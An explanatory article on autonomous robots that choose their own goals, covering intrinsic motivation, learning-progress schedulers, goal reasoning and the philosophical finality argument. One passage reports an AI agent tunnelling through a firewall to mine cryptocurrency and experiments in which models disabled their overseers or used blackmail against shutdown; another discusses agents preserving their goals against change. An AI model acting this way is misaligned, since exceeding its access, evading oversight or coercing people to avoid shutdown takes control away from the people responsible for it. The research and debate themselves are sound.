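# Self-set goals and human constraints in autonomous robots

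## What autonomy, goals and constraints mean for a robot

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering each movement. Most work on tasks that people give them, such as cleaning a floor, carrying a tray or driving to an address. Researchers have also built robots that choose some of their own goals. These robots practise skills that nobody asked for, propose tasks to themselves or revise their original goals. The people around them still want limits on what they do, and philosophers and engineers have asked whether a robot can set its own goals and stay within those limits.

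For example, the owners of a household robot, an arm and a camera on wheels, might go to work and leave it in the kitchen with no task. Its designers built it to learn, so it starts practising. It opens drawers, pushes a mug along the counter and tries to put one mug on top of another. After an hour it can stack mugs reliably and moves on to wine glasses, some of which break. A robot like this also looks for things it hasn't encountered before, which could include the objects in a guest's bag or a room that the owners want it to stay out of. Nobody told it to do any of this, and it isn't malfunctioning.

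In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) study robots of this type. Their field is open-ended learning, in which a robot keeps learning without an assigned task. It is driven by intrinsic motivation, an internal signal such as novelty or growing skill that rewards the robot for exploring. The researchers regard these robots as arguably the hardest case for matching a robot's behaviour to what people want, because they are designed to explore, and exploring is how they pick up behaviour that people don't want. Such a robot may break glass, and it may also spend its days getting good at things that no user needs.

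### Automation and two senses of autonomy

Machines have long acted without human control. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, gives fire alarms and airbags as examples. This is automation, in which a machine takes over an activity and follows a procedure written in advance. Many robots do no more than that. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes typical industrial robots as following completely defined scripts, with very little sensing and no learning. For bidt, autonomy begins when a task becomes so complex that programmers cannot specify what the machine should do in every situation, so even they cannot always predict its behavior.

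In most of robotics, autonomy means operational autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human guidance. A robot that sweeps the kitchen and finds its own way around the chairs has this kind of autonomy, but a person still assigns the task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes this condition in its definition, quoted by bidt, which refers to goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)".

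Philosophers usually mean something stronger by autonomy. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig defines full autonomy as the ability to decide one's own final goals or principles. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a fully autonomous agent might decide by itself to devote its efforts to gaining knowledge, or to justice. A self-driving car is not fully autonomous because it chooses its turns and speeds, but its makers decided that it should drive people safely from one place to another.

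Engineers do not separate the two senses this neatly. The international standard on AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), describes an AI system as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives". Yet its definition of autonomy, as bidt quotes it, covers a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control. The two passages are consistent if the goal the system modifies is subordinate to an objective that people set. The quoted definition does not require this, and bidt points out that the definition contradicts several others in which the goal is given beforehand.

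Research on human-robot interaction uses the term even more loosely. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four of the field's main venues. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 defined it, 137 of them only implicitly. They sorted the definitions into six forms of autonomy, and some papers used more than one. The kitchen examples below are not from the paper.

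| Form of autonomy | What it measures | In the kitchen | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator does while the robot runs | The robot sweeps with nobody at the controls | 178 |
| Shared | How far operator and robot both steer | The owner guides the arm, the robot adjusts its grip | 49 |
| Cognitive | How far the robot reasons, decides and learns | It works out that a glass stands too near the edge | 34 |
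| Non-deterministic | How much behaviour the designers left open before the robot starts running | It finds its own route to the sink | 18 |
| Physical | How freely the robot moves and powers itself | It roams the whole flat and recharges itself | 4 |
| Intentional | How far the robot works toward a goal that it represents internally | It is stacking mugs, not just bumping into them | 3 |

A robot can have one form of autonomy without another. For example, one that wanders at random with no operator has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. Kim and colleagues also use the distinction to explain why one study found that more autonomy makes people trust a robot more, while another found that it makes them trust it less. The first study seems to have varied how much humans intervened, and the second how clever the robot was.

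The last row, with three papers, is the one that concerns self-chosen goals. Most of the 500 papers had only one reader, who consulted colleagues on unclear cases, so a count that small could easily be off by a few, but no plausible error would explain the difference between 3 and 178. Even intentional autonomy falls short of full autonomy. A game-playing robot that picks its moves to maximise its chance of winning scores high on intentional autonomy, though somebody else decided that it should play and try to win.

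### What philosophers ask of self-rule

The philosophical sense of autonomy goes back to Immanuel Kant, who described it as giving oneself the law. A person does this when she keeps promises on a principle that she has worked out for herself and that any rational being could accept. If she keeps them because a ruler or a pastor demands it, she is following someone else's law, which Kant called heteronomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Kant also counted feelings and inclinations as outside influences on the will, so someone who smashes glasses because she feels like it is not governing herself either. By this standard, a robot that seeks novelty is more like a person following an appetite than a person governing herself.

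Kant was writing about morality, but recent philosophers more often discuss personal autonomy, which a person can have or lack in any part of life. In Gerald Dworkin's account, one of the best known, people have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette. They can also ask whether they want to be moved by those desires, which is second-order reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin at first held that an autonomous person must identify with the desires she acts on. After objections, he required only the capacity to ask whether she wants to be moved by them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* also requires the capacity to revise basic desires and values where there is reason to, and to act on the ones that remain. To meet this fuller standard, the kitchen robot would have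 to ask whether new things are worth pursuing, as well as preferring a new glass to an old mug, and its answer would have to affect what it did next.

Autonomy is different from freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) draws the usual distinction, in which freedom concerns whether anything stops a person from acting and autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are her own. Kim and colleagues make a similar point with a child whose parents have grounded her. She cannot go out, but she can still think, plan and set goals in her room.

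There are many degrees of autonomy between a sweeping robot and a Kantian lawgiver, and Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, measures them on three scales taken from the philosopher Margaret Boden. The first is how far an agent's own past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the second is how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of coming from an outside design, and the third is how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. The kitchen robot would do well on the first scale, since another robot of the same model in another kitchen would learn different things. It would get some credit on the second and little on the third. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent would also have to arrive at a plan for its own life and adapt it in response to experience, which Boden's scales leave out.

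### How much people can leave to the robot

For a robot with a job to do, a more practical measure of autonomy is how much people let it decide. The options can be ordered by level, with each level leaving more decisions to the robot than the one before.

1. The means. The owner says "put the mugs in the cupboard", and the robot picks the route, the grip and the speed.
2. The subgoals, which are goals that an agent pursues only as a means to something else. Given the same instruction, the robot works out that it must first open the cupboard and clear a shelf.
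3. The choice among given tasks. The owner leaves a list (sweep, wipe the counter, put the mugs away, keep the battery charged) and the robot decides what to do now and what to put off.
4. The invention of new tasks. There is no list, and the robot sets itself to stacking wine glasses.
5. The final goals. The robot considers whether learning is worth its time, decides that it isn't, and devotes itself to keeping the houseplants alive, for their own sake.

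Working robots already take the first two steps. A robot vacuum chooses its path, and a robot with a planner breaks a task into parts. Any robot that interrupts its work to recharge takes at least a modest form of the third. Baldassarre and colleagues treat the general version, ranking aims that compete at the same moment, as one of four problems that designers of open-ended robots have to solve. Some robots have reached the fourth step, but mostly in research laboratories and in settings much simpler than a real kitchen. The fifth step is hypothetical. Totschnig argues that a machine could reach it in principle, but does not suggest that anyone can build one today.

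A self-set goal is one that the robot generated or selected and that no person assigned to it. Clearing the shelf on the second step strictly fits this definition, but its only purpose is to carry out the owner's instruction. On the fourth step, the robot chose to stack glasses without an instruction that called for it. But its designers installed the drive to learn that guides which tasks it chooses, so the glass-stacking could fairly be described as a subgoal of "learn as much as possible".

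### Constraints

A constraint is a limit that people set on what the robot may do or cause, whatever goal it is pursuing. For example, "Don't break the glasses" applies when the robot is sweeping or stacking, and also when it takes up an activity that nobody has thought of yet.

A well-chosen goal may not remove the need for a constraint, as a hypothetical example from Baldassarre and colleagues shows. Their robot gains one point of utility whenever a person smiles at it. Its user gives it the mission of visiting her during the day, and each daytime visit earns another point. The robot also visits at night, while she is asleep. It neither gains nor loses points for this, because the reward for daytime visits does not penalize visits at other times. The user has to add a separate rule against visiting at night.

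Constraints also differ from orders. A particular person gives an order at a particular moment, usually to get something done. "Bring me a glass," for example, expires when the glass arrives. But some orders create constraints, such as "stay out of the bedroom this week" or "stop," which rules out nearly every action until somebody lifts it.

Robots also have physical limits. A robot with a short arm cannot reach the top shelf, even though nobody has forbidden it to. Wheeler, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, observes that gravity and wind shape what people do without taking away their control over it; a good footballer will even use the wind to bend a free kick. People can also enforce a constraint physically, with a cage or a lock. A lock may protect the same room as a "keep out" rule, but the rule leaves the robot physically able to enter.

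How much a constraint weighs against the robot's goals is a separate matter. A hard constraint is one that no gain on any goal can outweigh, and a soft constraint is a cost that enough gain can outweigh. Write *G*(*p*) for what a plan *p* gains on the robot's goals and *V*(*p*) for the number of glasses it breaks. Under a soft constraint the robot picks the plan with the highest value of

*G*(*p*) − λ*V*(*p*),

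where λ is the price of a glass. Under a hard constraint it first throws out every plan for which *V*(*p*) is above zero, and only then looks for the highest *G*(*p*).

The night-time rule in the example from Baldassarre and colleagues is soft, although it looks severe. The robot loses 10 points for breaking it. On one night the robot visits the sleeping user and also recharges, which earns 1 point, so it ends on −9. A visit that earned 11 points would be worth making. If no plan could earn as much as 10, the penalty would work like a hard constraint, provided the robot knew for certain what its actions would lead to, which it usually won't. Suppose the penalty applied only to waking the user, and a trip past the bed had a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so. The expected penalty would be a tenth of a point, so the robot would still make the trip to earn 1 point by recharging. Hard constraints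 can instead be too restrictive. A robot that may accept no chance of breaking a glass can hardly move its arm in a kitchen, so somebody has to decide how much risk counts as a violation.

Constraints also differ in when they are set. Designers fix some before the robot ever runs. In Baldassarre and colleagues' terms, these are among the robot's needs, the aims that designers hardwire, and a designer can give an ethical limit a higher priority than the other needs. Users add other constraints during operation, such as the rule about night visits, and the robot has to learn what they mean. Built-in limits apply from the first day, but no designer knew about the guest's bag. An owner can tell the robot about the bag, but this only helps if the robot understands her and complies. Kim and colleagues list the ability to disregard human commands as part of cognitive autonomy, and found only one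 paper in their 500 that used it. Designers and owners can each set either soft or hard limits.

The question is whether a robot on the fourth step of the ladder, or some day on the fifth, can set its own goals and still keep to limits that people set, including limits added after it has settled on a goal. The philosophical part is whether an engineered machine can have goals of its own, and whether a constraint would take that away. The engineering part is finding a design that keeps the glasses whole and the door shut while the robot goes on learning. There is also the question of who is responsible if a glass breaks anyway, or the robot empties the guest's bag onto the floor, when no person chose what the robot was doing.

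## How a robot comes to set its own goals

Engineers have two main ways of building a robot that sets some of its own goals. With intrinsic motivation, the robot practises whatever currently earns it the most internal reward. With goal reasoning, a planning system starts from tasks people assign and forms a new goal when events don't match its plan.

### Rewards for exploring

Many learning robots use reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions and gradually learns to repeat the ones that earn a numerical reward. Usually a designer ties the reward to a task, such as one point for each mug in the cupboard. An intrinsic reward depends instead on what the robot has experienced so far. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts intrinsic rewards into three families, roughly surprise, novelty and competence.

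A robot that seeks surprise learns to predict what its sensors will register next, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. If it predicts that a mug will slide when pushed and the mug tips over, the reward is high. After twenty pushes it predicts the tipping well, the reward shrinks, and it tries something else. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber developed early versions of this idea in 1991.

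Novelty rewards depend on how much a situation differs from the ones in the robot's memory, whether or not the robot could have predicted it. Competence rewards measure how much control the robot has. One of them, empowerment, is high when the robot's choice of action strongly affects what it senses afterwards, so a robot holding a mug scores higher than one wedged in a corner. Other competence methods reward a robot for learning a set of skills with clearly different results.

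Designers who leave a robot without a task still influence what it does through the reward they pick. Kutscher and colleagues trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and no other rewards, keeping the body, surroundings and amount of training the same. Some of the simulated flies never turned, or turned in only one direction. A competence method called DIAYN came closest to the movements and brain recordings of real flies.

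Some of these rewards also have a well-known weakness. A robot that seeks surprise could keep watching water splash from a running tap and learn nothing, because the splashing stays unpredictable however long it watches.

### The loop of a self-directed learner

A robot can follow an intrinsic reward without having any goal, simply by poking at things. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) describes a simple way for a robot to turn a surprising effect into a goal. The designer gave a robot a drive to reproduce unexpected effects, in this case one of its sensors switching on. Whenever such an effect occurred, the robot adopted the goal of making it happen again, and kept that goal until it had learned how. If the kitchen robot's elbow brushed a switch and the light came on, a drive like this would make the robot practise with the switch.

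Researchers call a learner autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", if it generates or picks its own goals and practises them. It repeats a loop:

1. It samples a goal from all the goals that it can represent.
2. It tries to reach that goal.
3. It checks whether it succeeded, and adjusts its behaviour.
4. It updates its estimate of how fast it is improving at that goal.
5. It samples again, favouring goals on which it is improving.

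The quantity in the fourth step is learning progress. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it with the probability *P*ₜ(*g*) that the learner achieves goal *g* after *t* rounds of practice. Ideally the learner would choose goals by their future progress over the next *k* rounds, *P*ₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − *P*ₜ(*g*), but it can't know that in advance. Like most researchers in this field, they use recent progress instead:

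*LP*(*g*) = |*P*ₜ(*g*) − *P*ₜ₋ₖ(*g*)|.

The learner chooses each goal with a probability equal to the absolute value of its progress on that goal divided by the sum of these values for all goals. Because the rule uses absolute values, the learner also practices goals at which it is getting worse, which helps it recover skills it is forgetting.

Suppose the kitchen robot has three goals, with the made-up success rates below. Total progress is 0.15 + 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.46, so stacking glasses gets 0.30 / 0.46, or about 65% of the practice. Learners usually also choose some goals at random, so that they can detect when a neglected goal becomes learnable. The last column shows the shares when a fifth of the choices are random, as they eventually are for Gaven and colleagues' learner.

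| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice | Share with a fifth at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 33% | 33% |
| Open the cupboard | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2% | 8% |
| Stack glasses | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 65% | 59% |

The robot mostly stacks glasses. It will stop when its success rate levels off, whether at 0.95 or at 0.55, because its progress is then zero. Because only progress counts, the cupboard would get the same 2% if the robot were very bad at it and its success rate had gone from 0.02 to 0.03. This also solves the problem of the running tap, since a robot that never gets better at predicting the splashes makes no progress there.

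The calculation ignores what the owner wants. If she needs the cupboard opened and hates the sound of glasses being stacked, the shares stay the same. Breakages affect the shares only if the robot counts a broken glass as a failure. If it knocks another glass off the counter while completing the stack, it has still succeeded. Baldassarre and colleagues developed their purpose framework to connect self-set goals to what people want.

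### Estimating progress on thousands of goals

A robot with three goals can keep a separate record of its progress on each. If it has thousands, it will have tried most of them rarely or never. Regularly testing itself on every goal would take longer than the practice. Designers can instead group similar goals and track progress by group, but then someone has to know beforehand which goals are alike.

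Gaven and colleagues built MAGELLAN to avoid both. A language model reads a goal written in English, and a small network attached to it estimates the chance of success. The system trains this network on the results of recent attempts and keeps older copies of it. Progress on a goal is the difference between the current network's estimate and an older copy's. Because the language model represents similar goals in similar ways, success at one goal also raises the estimates for others like it, including goals the system has never tried.

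The researchers tested it in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. The learner, a small language model with 248 million parameters, reads which objects are present and gets an instruction such as "grow lion". Growing a lion takes several steps and is impossible if there is no water for the plants. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and 0.1% involved carnivores, the hardest category. The learner practised for 500,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

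MAGELLAN was the only method without human-made groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Choosing goals at random and keeping a separate record for each goal both fell short. A method with human-made groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, largely because the researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the learner could easily avoid. On goals it had not practised, MAGELLAN's estimates of its own success rate were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate records and 0.09 for human-made groups. MAGELLAN's error was larger on carnivores, at 0.30.

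These results concern a language-model agent that has no body and acts in a text world, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to open-ended learning in the real world. The researchers also generated all 25,000 goals, and the agent decided only which to practise and when.

### Robots that chose their own practice

Physical robots have also learned by pursuing goals they chose themselves. Gaven and colleagues cite work by Forestier and colleagues (2022) in which robots guided by learning progress learned skills such as tool use in a few dozen hours.

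Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch (*tinyDSM*, 2026) built a much smaller robot, which has a volume of 36 cubic centimetres and runs on a cheap microcontroller. It starts with a record of its motors and sensors but no information about what its motor commands do. It chooses which skills to practise based on a mix of novelty, progress and difficulty. Within 15 minutes it progressed from straight lines and turns to geometric patterns such as a square. Nobody gave it the order of practice, but its designers supplied a graph showing the available skills and which ones it should learn before others.

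In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a full-sized robot arm, a table and eight tasks in reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Before each attempt, a language model that can interpret images identifies which tasks are possible given where the objects are. The system then favours tasks with a low recent success rate *p*, giving each a weight of 1 − *p*, with a small minimum so that no possible task is excluded. The model judges whether the attempt succeeded by comparing pictures taken before and after it.

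Average success over five runs, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. The robot improved noticeably more slowly when the researchers removed its preference for tasks it did poorly. In one six-hour run it made 456 attempts, and a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, usually because the robot had dropped something in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The robot picked tasks from a fixed list, which the method requires because a rule that favours failure would give an impossible task the highest weight. Fang and colleagues therefore included only tasks at which the robot already had some success.

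Practice also has drawbacks that these rules leave out. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, set up a small arm to move a cube into a tray and back. In its first session, the arm spent 242 of its 434 working seconds on failed attempts. Near the end it twice failed to pick up the cube from the same position, and its simple scheduling rule would have sent it back there indefinitely. They propose choosing practice by the expected gain in skill minus a penalty for time, wear on the joints and calls for human help. This has the same form as the soft constraint on broken glasses, and a designer could add a penalty for breakages. So far they have run only two simpler rules on the arm, and have tried the one with penalties only on recorded data.

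In these three recent experiments, people wrote the list of things to practise. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents propose their own tasks, which comes closer to the robot that takes up glass-stacking without a list. The agents look at a scene, suggest candidate tasks and score each by multiplying its novelty by its learnability. Novelty is higher for combinations of object and skill that the agents have rarely tried. Learnability is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the average success rate of the skills that the task requires. It peaks at 1 when *r* is 0.5, falls to 0.36 at 0.1 or 0.9, and is zero when the skills always fail or always work. When an attempt succeeds, the agents save the program that controlled the robot so they can reuse it.

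All of this play took place in simulation. After 50 rounds, the full system solved 44.3% of new simulated tasks, compared with 38.3% after practice on random tasks and 36.3% with no practice. The researchers then gave the saved programs to a physical robot, which succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts to pick up a cube or put it in a bowl, compared with 24 of 80 without the programs. That difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated results are better evidence that the choice of practice tasks helps, though some of the programs may well carry over to real hardware.

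### Goal reasoning

A robot with a job may also need a new goal because something has gone wrong. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes systems that keep reconsidering which goals to pursue while they work. The simplest model is goal-driven autonomy, which Molineaux, Klenk and Aha introduced in 2010. A planner receives a goal and produces a list of actions, with the expected result of each one. The system then monitors the plan in four steps. Suppose the owner has told the kitchen robot to put the mugs away.

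1. Detect a discrepancy. The robot expects a dry floor between the counter and the cupboard, but its camera shows a puddle.
2. Explain it. The robot infers that somebody left the tap running and the sink has overflowed.
3. Form a goal. It adds "turn off the tap" to its goals.
4. Rank the goals. The tap comes before the mugs, so it plans for the tap and returns to the mugs later.

Aha's group tested this on a 19-kilogram underwater vehicle. Such vehicles can be out of contact with their operators for weeks, so nobody may be available to give them a new goal. The group told the vehicle to survey an area and come back, and then simulated an unexpected surface vessel. If the vehicle detected only engine noise, it registered a discrepancy, attributed it to a nearby vessel and carried on. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, formed the goal of retreating to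 a safe point, and resumed the survey when the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, which used the real vehicle but still simulated the other vessel.

The vehicle decided when to retreat, but people had written the rule that it should retreat in response to pings. Aha recommends goal reasoning for settings too varied for designers to list the right goal for every situation. With a complete list, the robot could just look up its goal. In the sea trials, the designers had listed goals for the few situations that mattered. The trials therefore show that the four steps work on a real vehicle, but they give little evidence of how it would handle an event nobody had foreseen.

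Goal-driven autonomy does not explicitly include constraints on goals. Aha and colleagues later developed a model that stores each goal with a set of constraints and refines them as the plan develops. A system that can rank goals can also set aside a goal it was assigned. Some researchers build agents to do this deliberately, such as the rebel agents in *R-HTN* (2026).

More recent systems use language models to propose the goals. AutoRT, for example, suggests activities for robots that are collecting training data. *CAFE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to housework. Its robot receives three categories (cleaning, safety and storage) rather than a particular instruction. It explores, records what it sees, and uses a language model to draft tasks, fill in the steps and check them. If an action has an unexpected effect, the robot stops and revises its plan.

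The researchers listed jobs in advance and hid the list from the system. In 12 simulated scenes, using the model Qwen3-Max, the system found 92% of the listed jobs in the hardest tier. Its plans met 82% of requirements such as opening a cabinet before putting a cup in it, compared with 52% without the checking stage. The researchers ran only short demonstrations on a physical robot. In one, it mopped up a water spill before tidying. The three categories of cleaning, safety and storage keep the system's self-set goals close to what a household would plausibly want. They would also rule out most of what a robot driven by learning progress does, such as stacking wine glasses for practice.

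### Goals that nobody designed

In all of these systems, designers deliberately built the part that generates or selects goals. They may not foresee that the robot will start stacking glasses, but they can find the calculation that led to it and change that calculation. Goals can also arise without such a part.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave language-model agents simulated bodies on a small island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Thirteen agents each spent 30 hours there without a task or reward, although their instructions described them as curious and easily bored. They built towers, invented a version of bowling and spelled out a name in blocks. One threw the ring harder and harder until it flew into the sea.

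The agents also learned from this by writing notes. When the researchers later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, they placed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for agents without the experience. The activities came from a short description of a curious character and a model trained largely on human writing, with no programmed reward for novelty or progress. The experiment was entirely simulated, and the agents received text descriptions of their surroundings.

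The researchers wanted the agents to find something to do, though nobody intended it to be bowling. *Goals Without Authors*, by the research organisation LawZero, is about goals that developers never wanted. LawZero distinguishes explicit agency, which engineers build in, from implicit agency, which emerges from training. For example, a program that makes a model keep acting until it finishes a task is explicit agency. LawZero argues that implicit agency comes from learning to imitate people who write about their goals, and that later training with rewards strengthens it.

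LawZero's most striking example comes from Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their AI agents had opened a connection through the firewall and used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites experiments in which models disabled the systems overseeing them or resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. It acknowledges that parts of these experiments were contrived, and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. Other researchers attribute the same behaviour to a failure to instil the right values. LawZero has an interest in tracing the problem to how current language models are trained, because it is developing an alternative to them.

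The source of an unwanted goal affects what a robot's owner or manufacturer can do about it. If the robot stacks glasses because of its learning-progress score, an engineer can remove glasses from the list of goals or switch off the score. An unintended drive inside a language model has no separate component to switch off, and developers may not know about it until the model acts on it. None of LawZero's cases involved a robot, but the systems described by Fang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues already rely on language models to select or propose what the robot does next, so an unintended drive in the model could affect the robot's goals.

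## Whether a built robot can have goals of its own

A robot might choose to stack wine glasses because a learning-progress score chosen by its designers favours that activity. Philosophers disagree about whether such a robot has any goals of its own. Those who doubt it give three different reasons: a rational machine would never give up the final goal it started with, engineers gave the robot its motives, and the robot has no life to maintain.

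### The finality argument

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI expect an intelligent machine to keep its original final goal for good. Totschnig, who disagrees with them, calls their reasoning the finality argument. It has four steps:

1. A rational agent judges every option by how well it serves the agent's present final goal.
2. Replacing that goal with another one is among the options.
3. An agent that replaces its goal stops working towards the old one, and so achieves less of it.
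4. Replacing the goal therefore scores badly by the present goal, and a rational agent won't do it.

If the argument is sound, no rational machine can be fully autonomous.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot that values only winning games. It would resist any attempt to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Yudkowsky (2008) applies the same reasoning to himself. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he now prefers that people stay alive. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency to preserve one's goals "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals. An intelligent agent will change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant, so a robot that moves on from mugs to glasses is not a counterexample.

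A lot depends on which goal the agent uses to judge its future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model agents whose actions can rewrite their own utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. In simplified notation, let *V*₀ be the agent's present utility function, *V*ₜ the one it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. One kind of agent maximises

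Σₜ *V*₀(*s*ₜ),

which judges the whole future by the present goal. Another kind maximises

Σₜ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ),

which judges each moment by whatever goal the agent has by then.

Suppose a robot's final goal is to stack mugs, and it expects to stack 40 tomorrow. It could instead give itself a new goal that earns a point for every second that passes. A robot that judges the switch by its present goal will keep that goal, because switching would mean stacking 0 mugs instead of 40. A robot that compares the points it would earn under each goal will switch, because a day has 86,400 seconds. The finality argument covers only the first kind of robot. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that such agents will not choose to modify their utility function, provided they require a strict improvement before they change anything.

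The robots that researchers have built so far are neither kind. A learner that directs its own practice chooses from a list of skills, but it keeps its learning-progress formula because it has no means of changing it. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) goes further and denies that current AI systems can generate, adjust or abandon goals by their own evaluation. That is too sweeping for robots that propose and drop practice tasks, though it's true of the formula that guides their choices.

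Even supporters of the finality argument allow exceptions. Bostrom mentions an agent that adopts the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it enough to make deals. An agent might also delete part of its utility function if that part is unlikely to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a case where a more powerful machine captures one devoted to making paper clips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If the captive gives in, it does so because refusing would mean fewer paper clips. In all these cases, the agent changes its goal because the change serves the old one. It never concludes that another goal is more worth pursuing, which full autonomy would require.

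Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the fourth step. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal makes no mistake about means and ends, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unachieved. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she still wants a blue wall, and stops on the second because she no longer wants one.

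In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that Marian goes wrong when she decides against the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she is making sure there won't be one. The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to end up blue, rather than just to spend today painting. In his replies, Southan also narrows the claim considerably by accepting that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and that a machine might keep its goals for other reasons.

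### Goals and what a machine believes

Totschnig first considers two easier objections and grants that supporters can answer both. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, as when an activist gives up politics for her family. Supporters reply that evolution left people with a jumble of instincts and no true final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a clear one. The second is that it seems stupid to keep making paper clips until the universe contains nothing else, as in Bostrom's best-known scenario. Supporters can reply that a machine need not share human ideas of what is absurd.

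Totschnig's own objection is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world, partly because the agent has to interpret what the goal means. A machine that makes paper clips would have to decide whether a bent wire still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left to clip. Defining the wire by its alloy and dimensions wouldn't settle the matter permanently, because technical terms rest on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. Anyone ordered today to collect phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things give off, would have to decide what the order could still mean. A learning machine would keep facing decisions like this, and nobody can foresee how it would make them. Totschnig regards this as full autonomy for all practical purposes.

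That seems too generous. Suppose the kitchen robot, whose goal is to keep the kitchen tidy, learns that the letters by the toaster are in order of urgency and stops sweeping them into a drawer. It now understands tidiness better, but it hasn't considered whether tidiness is worth pursuing. Totschnig's point is a stronger argument against the hope that people can control a very intelligent machine just by wording its goal carefully.

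Totschnig also argues that a machine's understanding affects whether it accepts a goal at all. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand that a goal is worth pursuing only because of some value it serves. It would ask what value its own goal served, and would give the goal up if it found none. Philosophers disagree about whether values are objective facts or come from reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects the machine to revise its original goal on any of these accounts. He limits the claim to machines with general intelligence. A self-driving car learns only about road traffic, so it will never discover a reason to doubt that driving people around is worthwhile.

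If Totschnig is right, people need not fear a machine that makes paper clips forever, but they also cannot count on one that serves them forever. He considers this part of his case incontrovertible, but Bostrom had already disputed its main step. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends, and he argues that a machine could combine almost any amount of it with almost any final goal. Even if some moral truths move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly and lack the faculty for grasping them. It might also recognize that nothing justifies more paper clips and keep making them, much as a smoker can agree that nothing justifies the next cigarette and still smoke it. Totschnig has described how a machine could change its final goal if its judgments about value move it to act, but he hasn't shown that every general intelligence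 would work that way.

Segerdahl (2022), a philosopher at Uppsala University, thinks participants in the debate require a truly human-like machine to match their picture of themselves, including full autonomy. He asks whether that is a sensible aim.

### Imperfect reasoners and imposed values

The computer scientist Louise Dennis rejects the finality argument on more practical grounds. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), she points out that no machine can have a perfect model of the world, because the model would have to be as complex as the world itself. An agent could therefore take an action without predicting that it would change the agent's utility function.

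Real systems also don't always look for the best option. A robot may take the first plan that is good enough when it is short of time, prefer a small safe gain to a larger risky one, or follow a rule that puts certain actions first whatever the reward. Once an agent accepts less than the maximum, it could change its goal even if it lost something by doing so. In AI planning, a goal is often a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, such as having enough paper clips, rather than a quantity to maximise.

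*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal drift as a common failure in present-day agents, in which an agent gradually departs from its intended objective as its interactions accumulate. The finality argument is therefore a poor guide to how actual machines behave. But goal drift does not bring these agents closer to full autonomy, because they haven't decided to change their goals. Dennis thinks agents that settle for "good enough" might sometimes change their utility function deliberately, which would bring them closer.

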